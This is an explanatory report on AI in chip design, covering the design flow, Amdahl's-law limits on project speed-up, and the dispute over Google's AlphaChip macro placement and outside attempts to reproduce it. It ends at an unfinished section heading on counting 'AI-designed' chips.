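# AI in chip design, materials research and drug discovery, 2020 to 2030

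## How chips are designed, and why saving time on one step is not enough

Since about 2020, companies and laboratories have applied machine learning to designing computer chips and to finding new materials and drug molecules. In each field, a program proposes a candidate, such as an arrangement of circuit blocks or a molecule, and a simulation or physical experiment tests how good it is. Developers report that some tasks that took specialists weeks now take hours. Whether the finished chip or medicine arrives much sooner depends heavily on the steps that the program does not change. Chip design illustrates this well because its steps follow a well-documented order.

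A chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are microscopic switches, and the metal wires between them. AMD's MI455X, an AI processor, has 320 billion transistors on 12 such pieces, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), an account of the design process from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. That is too many for a team to position one at a time, so engineers describe the chip in stages, each more detailed than the last, and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, check and lay out the circuit.

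### From specification to frozen code

A chip project begins with a product plan that covers what the chip is for, what competitors sell and when it has to reach the market. The plan leads to a specification with targets for power, performance and area (PPA). Area matters mostly because larger chips cost more to make. The targets conflict. For example, a transistor that drives more current makes a circuit faster but also leaks more power.

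Architects turn the specification into a block diagram that fixes the main units, memory sizes, connection widths and an area budget for each block. Teams typically also write a system model, a program in a language such as C++ that imitates what the chip should do. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) explains that later stages can compare their results with this model.

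Design engineers then turn the architecture into a register-transfer level (RTL) description, usually in a version of the language Verilog. This code specifies how data moves between the chip's registers (small storage elements) on every tick of its clock. The slowest path between two registers limits how fast the clock can tick, and this constraint causes trouble at every later stage. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 30% of the RTL in most modern designs is custom. The rest consists of blocks that the company reuses or licenses, such as processor cores from Arm.

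Verification starts from the RTL and the specification. It produces bug reports and, eventually, reasonable confidence that the code meets the specification. Most of it is simulation. Engineers define which inputs are legal, a tool generates millions of random legal inputs, and a checker compares the simulated outputs with those of a reference model. Engineers also use formal verification, in which software either proves that a property holds for every possible input or produces a counterexample. This works well on control logic, but the software runs out of capacity on blocks with wide data paths. Coverage figures track which lines, states and planned scenarios the tests have exercised. According to Wong and colleagues, the first 90% of test cases go quickly, but the remainder can take weeks of specially written tests. When the team has met its coverage goals and no serious bugs remain open,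 it freezes the RTL.

Programmers have to start work before the chip is made, so they load the RTL onto large arrays of reprogrammable chips. These run it about a thousand times faster than software simulation, which lets programmers boot an operating system months before the first chip is manufactured.

Errors get harder to trace as they pass through the design stages. Xu and colleagues describe how a small misreading of the specification can pass basic tests, then surface several stages later as a low-level fault that doesn't resemble the original mistake.

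### From code to a manufactured chip

Logic synthesis converts the frozen RTL into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. It also uses timing targets and a library of standard cells, which are ready-made logic gates approved by the chip factory, or foundry. *AutoEDA* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the synthesis tool translates the code into a graph of very simple gates, shrinks the graph and shortens its delays, then maps the result onto cells from the library. Another tool proves that the netlist behaves exactly as the RTL does.

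Physical design turns the netlist into a layout. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides the work into five steps:

- Floorplanning sets the outline of the chip, the regions for its blocks and the positions of its external pins. Engineers also place the macros here, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays.
- Power planning adds the grid that carries electricity across the chip.
- Placement gives every standard cell a legal position, with short wires and no overcrowding.
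- Clock tree synthesis builds the network that delivers the clock signal everywhere at nearly the same moment.
- Routing assigns each remaining connection to actual metal tracks.

Each step limits the next. A poor floorplan leaves placement with bad options, and bad placement leaves too little room for the wires or too little slack in the timing. Engineers therefore repeat these steps many times, and a timing failure can send them all the way back to the RTL.

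The finished layout goes through signoff, the last set of checks. Software compares the layout with the foundry's geometric rules (the manuals can exceed 1,000 pages), confirms that the wiring matches the netlist, and checks timing and voltage across a range of temperatures and manufacturing variations. The team then sends the foundry a file of geometric shapes, a step called tape-out.

The foundry uses the file to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer, and then uses the masks to make wafers. Wong and colleagues give eight to twelve weeks from tape-out to first silicon in one passage and three to four months for fabrication in another. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites 2021 figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. A leading-edge chip probably takes three to five months, or a few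 weeks less if the customer pays for priority. This stage does not seem to be getting shorter. SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* reports that factory cycle times have grown 14.8% a year since 2020, a rate that would double them in five years. That is hard to reconcile with Wong and colleagues' 2026 figures, so it is more believable that cycle times have grown than that they have grown this fast.

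Engineers then test the real chip. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes student projects in which this starts with power, clock and reset signals before moving on to software. Commercial chips also go through reliability tests at high temperature and a pass-or-fail test of every unit. If the first version has a serious fault, the team corrects the design and has the chip made again, a step called a respin. A small fix changes only some metal layers, but a large one usually means repeating much of the verification and making a full new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process.

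### Where the time goes

Designing a new leading-edge chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over 400 million dollars, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) in *Design Conductor*. They present these figures as common knowledge, and they work at Verkor, a company that builds an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, running tools and reacting to the results) to design chips. The time range is still plausible, because one pass through the EDA tools alone takes months even for a large team (*VeriLoC*, 2025).

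By every estimate, verification is the largest part of chip design. Krishna and colleagues estimate that it takes over half of spending, and Wong and colleagues up to 70% of effort. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 engineers and managers, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. The answers are self-reported, and Siemens sells verification software, but no better public data seems to exist.

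Siemens' *Part 8*, from its write-up of the survey's earlier 2022 round, reports about one verification engineer for each design engineer, and up to five for each on processors. Designers spent 49% of their time on verification. If verification engineers did nothing else, checking the design took close to three quarters of the two groups' combined hours. Debugging was the verification engineers' biggest task. Sigasi, another toolmaker, quotes a figure of 47% of their time from the 2024 round.

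Despite all this checking, fewer projects now reach production with their first silicon. The share was historically around 30%, then fell to 24% and then 14%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a commentary on the latest survey, Siemens' chief verification scientist Harry Foster gives 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the older figures are not strictly comparable. The 5% also represents fewer than twenty of the 320 respondents on chip projects. Still, the 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, and a drop that large between them is hard to dismiss. Foster declines to name a single cause. One possible cause, according to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, is that every block can pass its own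 checks while the product fails because of interactions between hardware, software and power behaviour that nobody had tested together.

### Automation before 2020

Machine learning came late to chip design, where by 2020 software had been choosing gates, positioning cells and drawing wires for decades. Into the 1970s, engineers drew circuits on graph paper, and technicians cut the shapes out of red film with knives. In 1971 the company Calma shipped a system for editing layouts on a computer. Synopsys released Design Compiler, the first commercial logic synthesis tool, in 1987. Cadence, formed by a merger in 1988, soon led the market for software that places cells and routes wires.

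A fair test compares a learned method with a skilled engineer using a mature commercial tool. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional EDA as deterministic algorithms that engineers run from scripts, checking the reports between stages. Before agents, according to the paper, machine learning improved single tasks within this process, such as placement and timing prediction, while people still set the objective and the data format.

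Decades of automation did not make chip projects short, because designs became more complex as the tools improved. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity rises by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the labour needed for a new design grows by a quarter every year. A new tool could therefore work as well as its maker promises without shortening the average schedule.

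### The propose-and-test loop and its cheap scores

Most of the learned methods, in chip design and elsewhere, work the same way. A program proposes a candidate, an evaluator scores it, and the program uses the score to propose a better one. Engineers have always done this by hand, changing a setting, rerunning the tool and reading the report. Machine learning changes the proposal step, because the program can now learn from thousands of earlier scores and sometimes from earlier chips.

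How well this propose-and-test loop works depends on how long each score takes. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) note in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that computing the true quality of a layout with industry tools takes many hours and sometimes over a day. At a day per score, a single evaluator could score 365 layouts a year, far too few for most methods that learn by trial and error. Developers therefore use a proxy measure, a quick score that stands in for the outcome that matters. Google, for instance, trained its placement method on a weighted average of estimated wire length and estimated crowding. To estimate length, a computer finds the smallest rectangle that encloses each group of connected points and adds its width to its height, which it can do without routing any wires.

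Total wire length is a sensible proxy because shorter wires tend to mean less delay and less power. But it is a sum over the whole circuit, while clock speed depends on the single slowest path, so a layout can reduce total wire length and still lower the clock speed. Searching hard makes this more likely, because a program that picks the best of ten thousand candidates by an imperfect score will tend to pick one whose score is too high. Wang adds that a proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness if its errors cluster near the limits that a design must meet, where decisions are close.

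Proxies improve at each later stage of design. Timing estimates are more reliable after placement than after synthesis, and more reliable still after routing, but each later estimate takes longer to obtain. A sensible loop uses the quick estimates to discard bad candidates and runs the slower ones only on the few that remain. In materials and drug research, the final test is a physical experiment or a trial in patients, and the gap in time and money between proxy and final test is much wider.

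### From a faster step to a faster project

Suppose that a new method makes some part of a project $s$ times faster (the step speed-up), and that this part took a share $p$ of the original schedule. If the steps run strictly one after another and everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor $S$, the project speed-up:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. It is the share of the original time that is unchanged plus what remains of the accelerated share.

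In an illustrative 24-month project, 60% of the work becomes five times faster. That work shrinks from 14.4 months to 2.9, the other 9.6 months are unchanged, and the project takes about 12.5 months, so $S$ is about 1.9. Even if the same 60% took no time at all, the project would still last 9.6 months and $S$ would be 2.5. The limit is much lower when the faster step is a smaller share of the project. In Wang's example, a step that takes 20% of the time becomes 20 times faster, which gives a project speed-up of 1.235 against a ceiling of 1.25. Speeding up that step further would barely shorten the project, and only covering more of the flow would help. Krishna and colleagues give this as their reason for building an agent that covers the flow from specification to layout.

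Wang also applies the idea to a whole chip project, through to a tested device, using invented shares and speed-ups as an illustration rather than a forecast. Specification and coding take 15% of the original time and become four times faster, verification takes 35% and becomes twice as fast, and manufacture takes 20% and barely changes. With modest gains elsewhere and a small allowance for overhead, the whole project becomes 1.47 times faster, so it takes 32% less time. In Wang's most favourable case, coding becomes eight times faster and verification four times faster, and the whole project becomes twice as fast.

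Real projects don't fit the formula's assumptions, so they can save more or less time than it predicts. Stages overlap, so the schedule depends on the longest chain of tasks that have to wait for one another, and speeding up a task outside that chain saves no time. Running generation and checking side by side can shorten a project even if the total work stays the same. But if a program produces candidates faster than simulators and reviewers can handle them, a queue builds up, and the number of accepted changes per week may fall.

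Respins matter at least as much. Wang expresses the expected delivery time as the time for a first pass plus, for each possible respin, its probability multiplied by the delay it causes. If a respin delays the chip by six months, a figure again used only for illustration, preventing one saves about half as much time as speeding up 60% of the project fivefold did in the example above. More careful verification can therefore deliver a working chip sooner, even though the verification itself takes longer.

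## Placing blocks on a chip with reinforcement learning

The best-known use of machine learning in chip design is a Google method for placing macros (large ready-made blocks) during floorplanning. Google researchers described it in a preprint in April 2020 and in *Nature* in 2021, and the company named it AlphaChip in 2024. The method uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a score as the reward. Google has manufactured several generations of its AI processors with AlphaChip layouts. But when researchers at the University of California, San Diego ran the released code on public designs, older methods usually produced better layouts using a small fraction of the computing.

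Macros were a sensible target because people still placed them largely by hand. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes engineers arranging the macros, waiting up to 72 hours for design tools to evaluate the layout, then adjusting it and repeating the process for months.

### How AlphaChip builds a layout

AlphaChip works on one section of a chip, or block, at a time, such as a memory controller. Each block can hold a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. The software first divides the block's area into a grid of at most 128 rows and 128 columns, although about 30 of each was typical in Google's experiments. It then groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters, with as few wires between clusters as it can manage, because placing millions of cells separately would take too long. Finally, it sorts the macros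 from largest to smallest, since a large macro is hard to fit in late.

A neural network converts the netlist into numbers that the placement program can use. The netlist is a graph whose points are macros and clusters and whose links are wires. Each point starts with a list of numbers for its type, size and position. The network uses the numbers of the two points on each link to compute new numbers for that link, then gives every point the average of its links. After a few rounds of this, the numbers for a macro also carry information about its neighbours and their neighbours. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this network to predict the score of each of 10,000 layouts, taken from five blocks of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI processor. They then removed the prediction layer and used the rest as the front end of the placement program.

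The program places macros one at a time. For each macro, a second part of the network, the policy, assigns a probability to every grid cell. The program rules out any cell where the macro would overlap another or leave the area more than 60% full. It then picks one of the remaining cells at random according to the probabilities and puts the centre of the macro there. The macro stays in place while the program places the next one.

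After the last macro, a simpler method places the clusters of standard cells. This force-directed placement treats each wire as a spring that pulls connected parts together, and adds a force that pushes overlapping clusters apart. The result is only a rough guess at where a commercial tool would put the cells, but it is quick, and it completes the layout so that the software can score it:

$$R = -(\text{wirelength} + \lambda \times \text{congestion} + \gamma \times \text{density})$$

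Wirelength is the rectangle-based estimate described earlier. Congestion measures how much of the wiring capacity the connections would use in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much congestion and density matter compared with wirelength. The part in brackets is the proxy cost, where lower is better, and the negative sign turns it into a reward.

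The program receives this number after placing the last macro, and zero at every earlier step, so the training algorithm has to work out from many layouts which choices helped. Another part of the network estimates the expected reward. When the result is better than that estimate, the algorithm makes the choices that led to it slightly more likely. Training takes tens of thousands of layouts.

Unlike older placement software, AlphaChip is pre-trained, meaning that it is first trained on earlier designs. Google trained one policy on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. That policy can lay out a new block in under a second, or it can be fine-tuned (trained further on the new block) for up to six hours. On Ariane, an open-source processor, Mirhoseini and colleagues found that a pre-trained policy's results levelled off more than 30 hours sooner than those of a policy trained from scratch. Pre-training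 on 20 blocks also gave better layouts than pre-training on two or five.

### What Google reported

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip takes under six hours to produce layouts that match or beat those of human engineers on all key measures. They tested it on five TPU blocks excluded from pre-training. They compared its layouts with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and with those produced by RePlAce, an academic placement program from UC San Diego.

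The results suggest that AlphaChip matched the engineers rather than beat them. On all five blocks, the slowest path missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in the engineers' layout. AlphaChip used less wire on three blocks and under 1% more on the other two. But on three of the five blocks, the total lateness of all paths that missed their deadlines was greater in AlphaChip's layout. By Google's criteria, RePlAce's layouts for three blocks were too slow or too crowded to use.

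Google's other comparison was with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that turned out to be central to the dispute. Annealing starts with a complete layout and changes it a little at a time, for example by swapping two macros, shifting one or flipping it over. If a change lowers the cost, the program keeps it. If the change raises the cost by an amount $\Delta$, the program still keeps it with probability

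$$P = e^{-\Delta/t}$$

where $t$ is a "temperature" that falls during the run. At a temperature of 0.005, the program keeps 37% of the changes that raise the cost by 0.005. By the time the temperature has fallen to 0.001, it keeps fewer than 1% of them. Accepting some bad changes early on lets the search escape from a layout that no single change would improve. The name comes from the slow cooling of metal, which lets the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement.

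Mirhoseini and colleagues gave annealing 2,880 CPU-hours and AlphaChip 1,920, counting one graphics processor (GPU) as ten ordinary processors (CPUs). Annealing's layouts had on average 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's. Wire length and congestion are both components of the proxy cost. The researchers did not report how fast the annealed layouts would run or how much power they would use.

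*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, three chips that it sent to the factory between August 2020 and October 2022. Google also adopted seven AlphaChip layouts for Axion, its general-purpose data centre processor. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

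### The dispute from 2022 to 2024

The first challenge came from inside Google, where a group that included Satrajit Chatterjee wrote the manuscript "Stronger Baselines" in 2022. It argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with a poor version of annealing. The group let annealing make two more kinds of change (moving a macro to a new place and shuffling several at once), started it from a more sensible layout and gave both methods equal computing time. Markov (2023) reports in *The False Dawn* that this version usually reached a better proxy cost than AlphaChip, and sooner. On 17 public circuits, AlphaChip's estimated wirelength was about 20% longer than that of earlier methods.

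Google declined to publish the manuscript. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found its conclusions unsupported by its experiments, and that they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. Google dismissed Chatterjee, who sued for wrongful termination. Communications of the ACM (2023) reported that the complaint alleges that flaws in the original study favoured reinforcement learning. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and cite a court filing in which a Google investigator says Chatterjee admitted having no evidence of fraud. Outsiders cannot check either side's TPU results because the blocks are private.

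Google released AlphaChip's code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training, which made outside tests possible. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), from a UC San Diego team led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, notes that both the data and the code were incomplete. The team had to reconstruct the force-directed placer and the proxy cost calculation, which Google supplied only as compiled programs. In most of its tests, human experts and simulated annealing produced better layouts than AlphaChip.

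Kahng reviewed the *Nature* paper before publication and wrote an admiring commentary to go with it, so it is hard to portray him as hostile from the start. He retracted the commentary in September 2023. He is also a co-author of RePlAce, the program that Google claimed to have beaten.

Markov, who published his critique in June 2023, is even less neutral. He co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues object that he concealed his part in the manuscript. The magazine that published the critique in 2024 has since attached an expression of concern to it, and the critique's content and disclosures are under investigation.

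Several of his technical points are sound regardless of who makes them. The proxy cost does not include timing, so AlphaChip's better timing on five blocks could easily be luck. Google also compared a six-hour run with "months" of human work without saying what the engineers did in those months, which may have included waiting for tools and changing the design itself. He also complains that Google ran RePlAce on clusters of cells, although it was built to place individual cells. This point is weaker, because Mirhoseini and colleagues say that clustering improved RePlAce's results. Finally, he points to an open contest for macro placement in 2023, in which the top six teams all used conventional optimization. But Google did not enter, and the rules penalized any program that took longer than ten minutes.

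*Nature* began its own investigation in September 2023. A year later it published an addendum that described more of the method, including that it used a rough initial layout from a commercial tool when forming the clusters. Google released a policy pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks at the same time. According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*'s editor told them that little in the paper needed correcting. The addendum did not make the TPU designs public, and the lack of access to them remained the main obstacle to replication.

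In November 2024 Goldie and colleagues replied in detail to the UC San Diego assessment, arguing that the team had not properly tested AlphaChip. They said it had skipped pre-training, which they consider the method's main advantage, used far less computing than Google and stopped training too early. They also objected that the team's test designs used older generations of manufacturing technology, labelled 45 and 12 nanometres (nm). Google's blocks used newer technology, below 7 nm, in which wiring becomes congested at lower densities. The criticism about pre-training was partly unfair, because when the team ran its tests Google had released neither a pre-trained policy nor the designs it used for pre-training. But if pre-training matters as much as Google says, the 2023 results could not show how good AlphaChip is.

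### The updated assessment

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, repeated the work with these objections in mind. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the paper in December 2025.

| Objection | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Training from scratch only | Fine-tuning of Google's released policy, plus the team's own pre-training |
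| Too little computing | 8 GPUs, 26 data-collecting jobs | 8 GPUs, 256 data-collecting jobs |
| Training stopped early | 200 rounds of training | Up to 400 rounds, with repeat attempts when training failed |
| Old technology | 45 nm and 12 nm | 7 nm as well |
| Rewritten code | Two parts reconstructed by the team | Google's own program for the reported proxy costs |

The team still used less computing power than Google, which had used 16 GPUs and 512 data-collecting jobs. This probably matters little, because Google's later work recommended a setup with eight GPUs and found that extra data-collecting jobs make training faster but not better. One result is also direct evidence that the team ran AlphaChip properly. On a 7 nm version of Ariane, the only TPU-era example Google has published, the team's fine-tuned policy reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 of Google's best published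 run.

The main test used three open-source processor designs: Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220 and MemPool Group with 324. The team prepared each design in three technologies, which gave nine cases. It used Cadence's commercial software to place the standard cells and route every wire, so it could measure the finished layout instead of relying on the proxy. It compared AlphaChip with human experts, RePlAce, simulated annealing and Cadence's commercial macro placer.

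The team also improved its annealing program. It now runs 80 searches at once, and nine times during the run it replaces the other layouts with copies of the best eight. The program uses a quarter as many processors as the team's 2023 version and achieves proxy costs up to 26% lower.

Cadence's tool produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases and came within 2% of annealing in the ninth. Although AlphaChip trains to reduce the proxy cost, it achieved the lowest proxy cost in only three cases, while annealing did so in the other six. AlphaChip did better than annealing on total lateness in most cases, but on the two larger designs, human experts beat it on the measures from the *Nature* paper in five of six cases.

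Pre-training helped less than Google had said it would. On Ariane, the policy took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without it. Pre-training mattered more on an enlarged version of Google's example, with 532 macros, where Google's pre-trained policy succeeded and training from scratch failed. Even on that design, annealing reached a slightly better proxy cost in 10 hours than AlphaChip did in 189 hours.

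AlphaChip's training was also erratic. With identical settings on the same machine, one run could produce a usable layout and another could produce none. This is a problem for engineers who have to reproduce a layout after a small design change.

The 2023 assessment had suggested that starting from the commercial tool's initial layout reduced AlphaChip's wirelength by up to 10%. With the newer code, the team found no such benefit, so Goldie and colleagues were right on this point. To address the complaint that it had compared AlphaChip with commercial software released years later, the team also tested Cadence's 2019 version, which predates the *Nature* paper. On the 7 nm Ariane design, that version used only about 4% more wire than the 2021 version, and still less than AlphaChip.

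### How a better score gave a worse layout

BlackParrot in 45 nm technology shows why AlphaChip can succeed at its own task and still produce a poor layout. In these tests both weights were 0.5, so

$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wirelength} + 0.5 \times \text{density} + 0.5 \times \text{congestion}$$

For the fine-tuned AlphaChip layout, this gives 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970. For Cadence's layout, it gives 0.050 + 0.5 × 0.882 + 0.5 × 1.066 = 1.024. Lower is better, so AlphaChip's score is better by 0.054. But after routing, Cadence's layout had 30% less wire than AlphaChip's, used 3% less power and had about a quarter of the total lateness.

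| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 | about 19,100 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | not applicable |

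The two layouts' scores differ mainly because of density. Cadence's shorter estimated wirelength lowers its cost by 0.016, but its tighter packing adds 0.0635 and its slightly higher congestion adds 0.0065. The wirelength term correctly favored Cadence's layout, but the density term outweighed it. Cadence's tool could route both layouts without breaking any manufacturing rules, so the looser packing brought no visible benefit.

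The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and Cadence's layout would score better if both were below about 0.11. The *Nature* paper gives weights of 0.01, which would make the scores 0.069 for Cadence and 0.084 for AlphaChip (lower is better), assuming the terms are scaled the same way. AlphaChip would not necessarily lose with other weights, because training on a different score would have produced a different layout. Goldie and colleagues say the weights probably need adjusting for older technology, but the gap was just as large when the team moved BlackParrot to 7 nm, where Cadence's layout had 31% less wire than AlphaChip's.

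On this design, the method with the best proxy cost had the worst timing, and the human expert had the worst proxy cost and the best timing. Because six layouts of one design could mislead, the team also compared 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane design, all with good proxy costs. It measured how closely the ranking by proxy cost matched the rankings by routed wire length and by the lateness of the slowest path, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The coefficient was 0.40 for wire length and 0.05 for lateness. If two of these layouts are picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost has less wire about 70% of the time and better worst-path timing about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

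Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar test in the 2023 assessment because the test left out layouts with high proxy costs. Including them would probably raise the correlation, but that would not help AlphaChip much, since late in training it has to choose among good layouts. Goldie and colleagues also argued that weak proxies can still be useful, and compared the proxy cost with next-word prediction, the task on which developers train language models. That is true in general, but it does not help when another program finds better layouts without this proxy.

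The difference in computing is enormous. Cheng and colleagues count the fine-tuned AlphaChip run as 8 GPUs, each worth 10 CPUs, plus 256 data-collecting jobs, for 64 hours:

$$(8 \times 10 + 256) \times 64.01 \approx 21{,}500 \text{ CPU-hours}$$

Annealing used 80 processors for 11.2 hours, or 896 CPU-hours. Cadence's tool used eight processors for 20 minutes, or less than three CPU-hours. The figure for AlphaChip is on the high side, because the team doubled the suggested length of training and estimates that its machines ran at less than half the speed of Google's recommended setup. Even if the figure were five times smaller, AlphaChip would still have used far more computing time than the other two methods.

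Run time is a bigger problem than cost, because engineers repeat placement many times as the design changes. In 64 hours, Cadence's tool could place the same macros almost 200 times. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run costs about 2,100 dollars and the annealing run about 36, both trivial compared with the cost of a modern chip.

### What Google's production use shows

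No outsider has been able to compare AlphaChip with Google's engineers and the best commercial tools on TPU blocks, which is the test that matters most to Google's claim. The designs are secret, as are the 20 blocks that Google used for pre-training. A policy pre-trained on TPU blocks may well do better on another TPU block than on BlackParrot, but Cheng and colleagues could not check this. Their 7 nm tests used an academic model of the technology rather than a real factory process, and the file for Google's public Ariane example lacks the timing data needed for a full evaluation. Cheng and colleagues also left out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for placing the clusters, because they wanted to test the method published in *Nature*.

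Google does not appear to have published a reply to the updated assessment, nor do AlphaChip's lead authors, who have since founded the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence. Goldie and colleagues had earlier said that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before the code was released. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction outside Google.

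Production use is still evidence for the method. A TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and Google had little reason to accept worse layouts for the sake of a research paper. Goldie and colleagues say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the method, and the number of layouts it accepted then rose from 10 to 25 over three generations. This would be hard to explain if AlphaChip's layouts were as poor on TPU blocks as on BlackParrot.

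Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked layouts without knowing which method had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If these results are accurate, AlphaChip was the best option available to Google at the time. But Google has not released the layouts or named the tools, citing licences that forbid public comparisons. Markov notes that Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google had obtained better results from commercial tools before it submitted the paper.

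The production record is weaker evidence of how AlphaChip compares with well-implemented annealing, or with commercial placers since 2020. Google DeepMind's published chart shows wire savings relative to the layouts of Google's own design team. If the chart covers only the blocks where the TPU team chose AlphaChip, it overstates the typical saving, because engineers would have rejected the method where it did badly. Google has not published how many blocks each TPU contains, or how much sooner any TPU was ready because of AlphaChip. Human experts in the UC San Diego tests needed less than 12 hours for each design, so Google's engineers probably spent most of their months of work on tasks other than positioning macros.

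The most likely explanation is that AlphaChip works well on designs similar to those it was trained on, at a company with plenty of computing power and engineers who can discard its failed layouts. The evidence that it is a better general method for placing macros is weak, and the public tests suggest that it is not.

### Learning the score from expert layouts

If the score is the weak point, one remedy is to learn a better one. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), from Nanjing University and Huawei, argue that experts consider things that are hard to put into a formula, such as avoiding awkward gaps between macros. The team therefore trains a reward model on finished expert layouts.

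A finished layout does not record the order in which an expert made decisions, so researchers assume that the expert placed the macros one by one. This turns a single layout into a series of choices. The expert's position for each macro should earn more reward than other legal positions. One version of the reward model learns directly from comparisons between the expert's position and a random alternative. Another infers a reward that would explain the expert's whole sequence of choices. A placement program then trains on the learned reward, receiving a score after every macro instead of one score at the end.

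Chen and colleagues tested how well a reward captures expert judgement by measuring how often it ranked the expert's position above a set of random ones. On a large contest design, a reward based only on the estimated wire length between macros ranked the expert's position higher 12% of the time. The model trained on comparisons was right every time on the design it had learned from, but only 9% of the time on a very different one, no better than an untrained model. It had evidently memorized its examples. The model trained on whole sequences was less accurate on the familiar design, at 78%, but reached 38% on the unfamiliar one.

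The second model also gave better layouts on seven contest designs that it had not trained on, using 9% less wire on average than the same placement program with the wire-based reward and causing much less congestion. Another reinforcement learning method ranked higher on the slowest path. On the two designs used for training, the model's layouts needed 12% and 16% more wire than those of the experts it imitated, and had more total lateness. Chen and colleagues did not compare the model with simulated annealing or a commercial macro placer, the two methods that did best against AlphaChip.

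## Automatic tuning of design tools and learned circuits

Programs that choose the settings of a commercial design tool, but leave the layout to the tool itself, have spread much further in industry than AlphaChip. Synopsys launched DSO.ai in 2020, and Cadence launched Cerebrus in 2021. By the two companies' own counts, customers have used these products in well over a thousand tape-outs. Researchers at Nvidia and Google have also used trial and error to design small circuits directly, and Nvidia has published enough detail for outsiders to judge its results.

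### One cycle of tuning

A tool that places cells and routes wires has many settings, which control how tightly it packs the cells, how hard it works to avoid crowded wiring, how much timing margin it keeps and whether it may use fast gates that leak more power. The best values differ between designs, and the settings interact. Tighter packing shortens the wires until there is no room to route them. Twenty settings with three options each give about 3.5 billion combinations. Synopsys (2023) describes the manual search for a good combination as months of experimentation.

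An engineer gives the tuning program a design, a goal (such as the lowest power at a fixed clock speed) and a limit on how much computing it can use. The program starts a batch of runs with different settings. When they finish, it reads the PPA figures from the tool's reports, finds which settings were associated with good results, and chooses the next batch. DSO.ai uses reinforcement learning to make this choice. After the last batch, the engineer picks one of the best layouts and puts it through the usual signoff checks.

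The main drawback is that every trial is a real run of the design tool. In a hypothetical search of five batches of 30 runs, with each run taking a day, the program would need five days and 150 machine-days, and would use 30 software licences at once. STMicroelectronics, one of the customers that Synopsys quotes, rented the computing from Microsoft's cloud. Synopsys does not give the number of runs behind its customers' results, which makes them hard to interpret, because a program that tried 150 random combinations would probably also beat an engineer who had time for five.

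A search can start from the results of an earlier one. This suits chip projects because engineers lay out the same block again whenever its code changes, and settings that worked last week will probably still be close to the best. The same settings are less likely to work well for a different kind of block or a new manufacturing process.

Tuning avoids AlphaChip's biggest weakness, the proxy cost, because the tuning program can score a layout by its timing and power after routing. Tuning also builds on decades of work on the underlying tool, so a poor choice of settings usually wastes only one run.

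### Who counts the "AI-designed" chips

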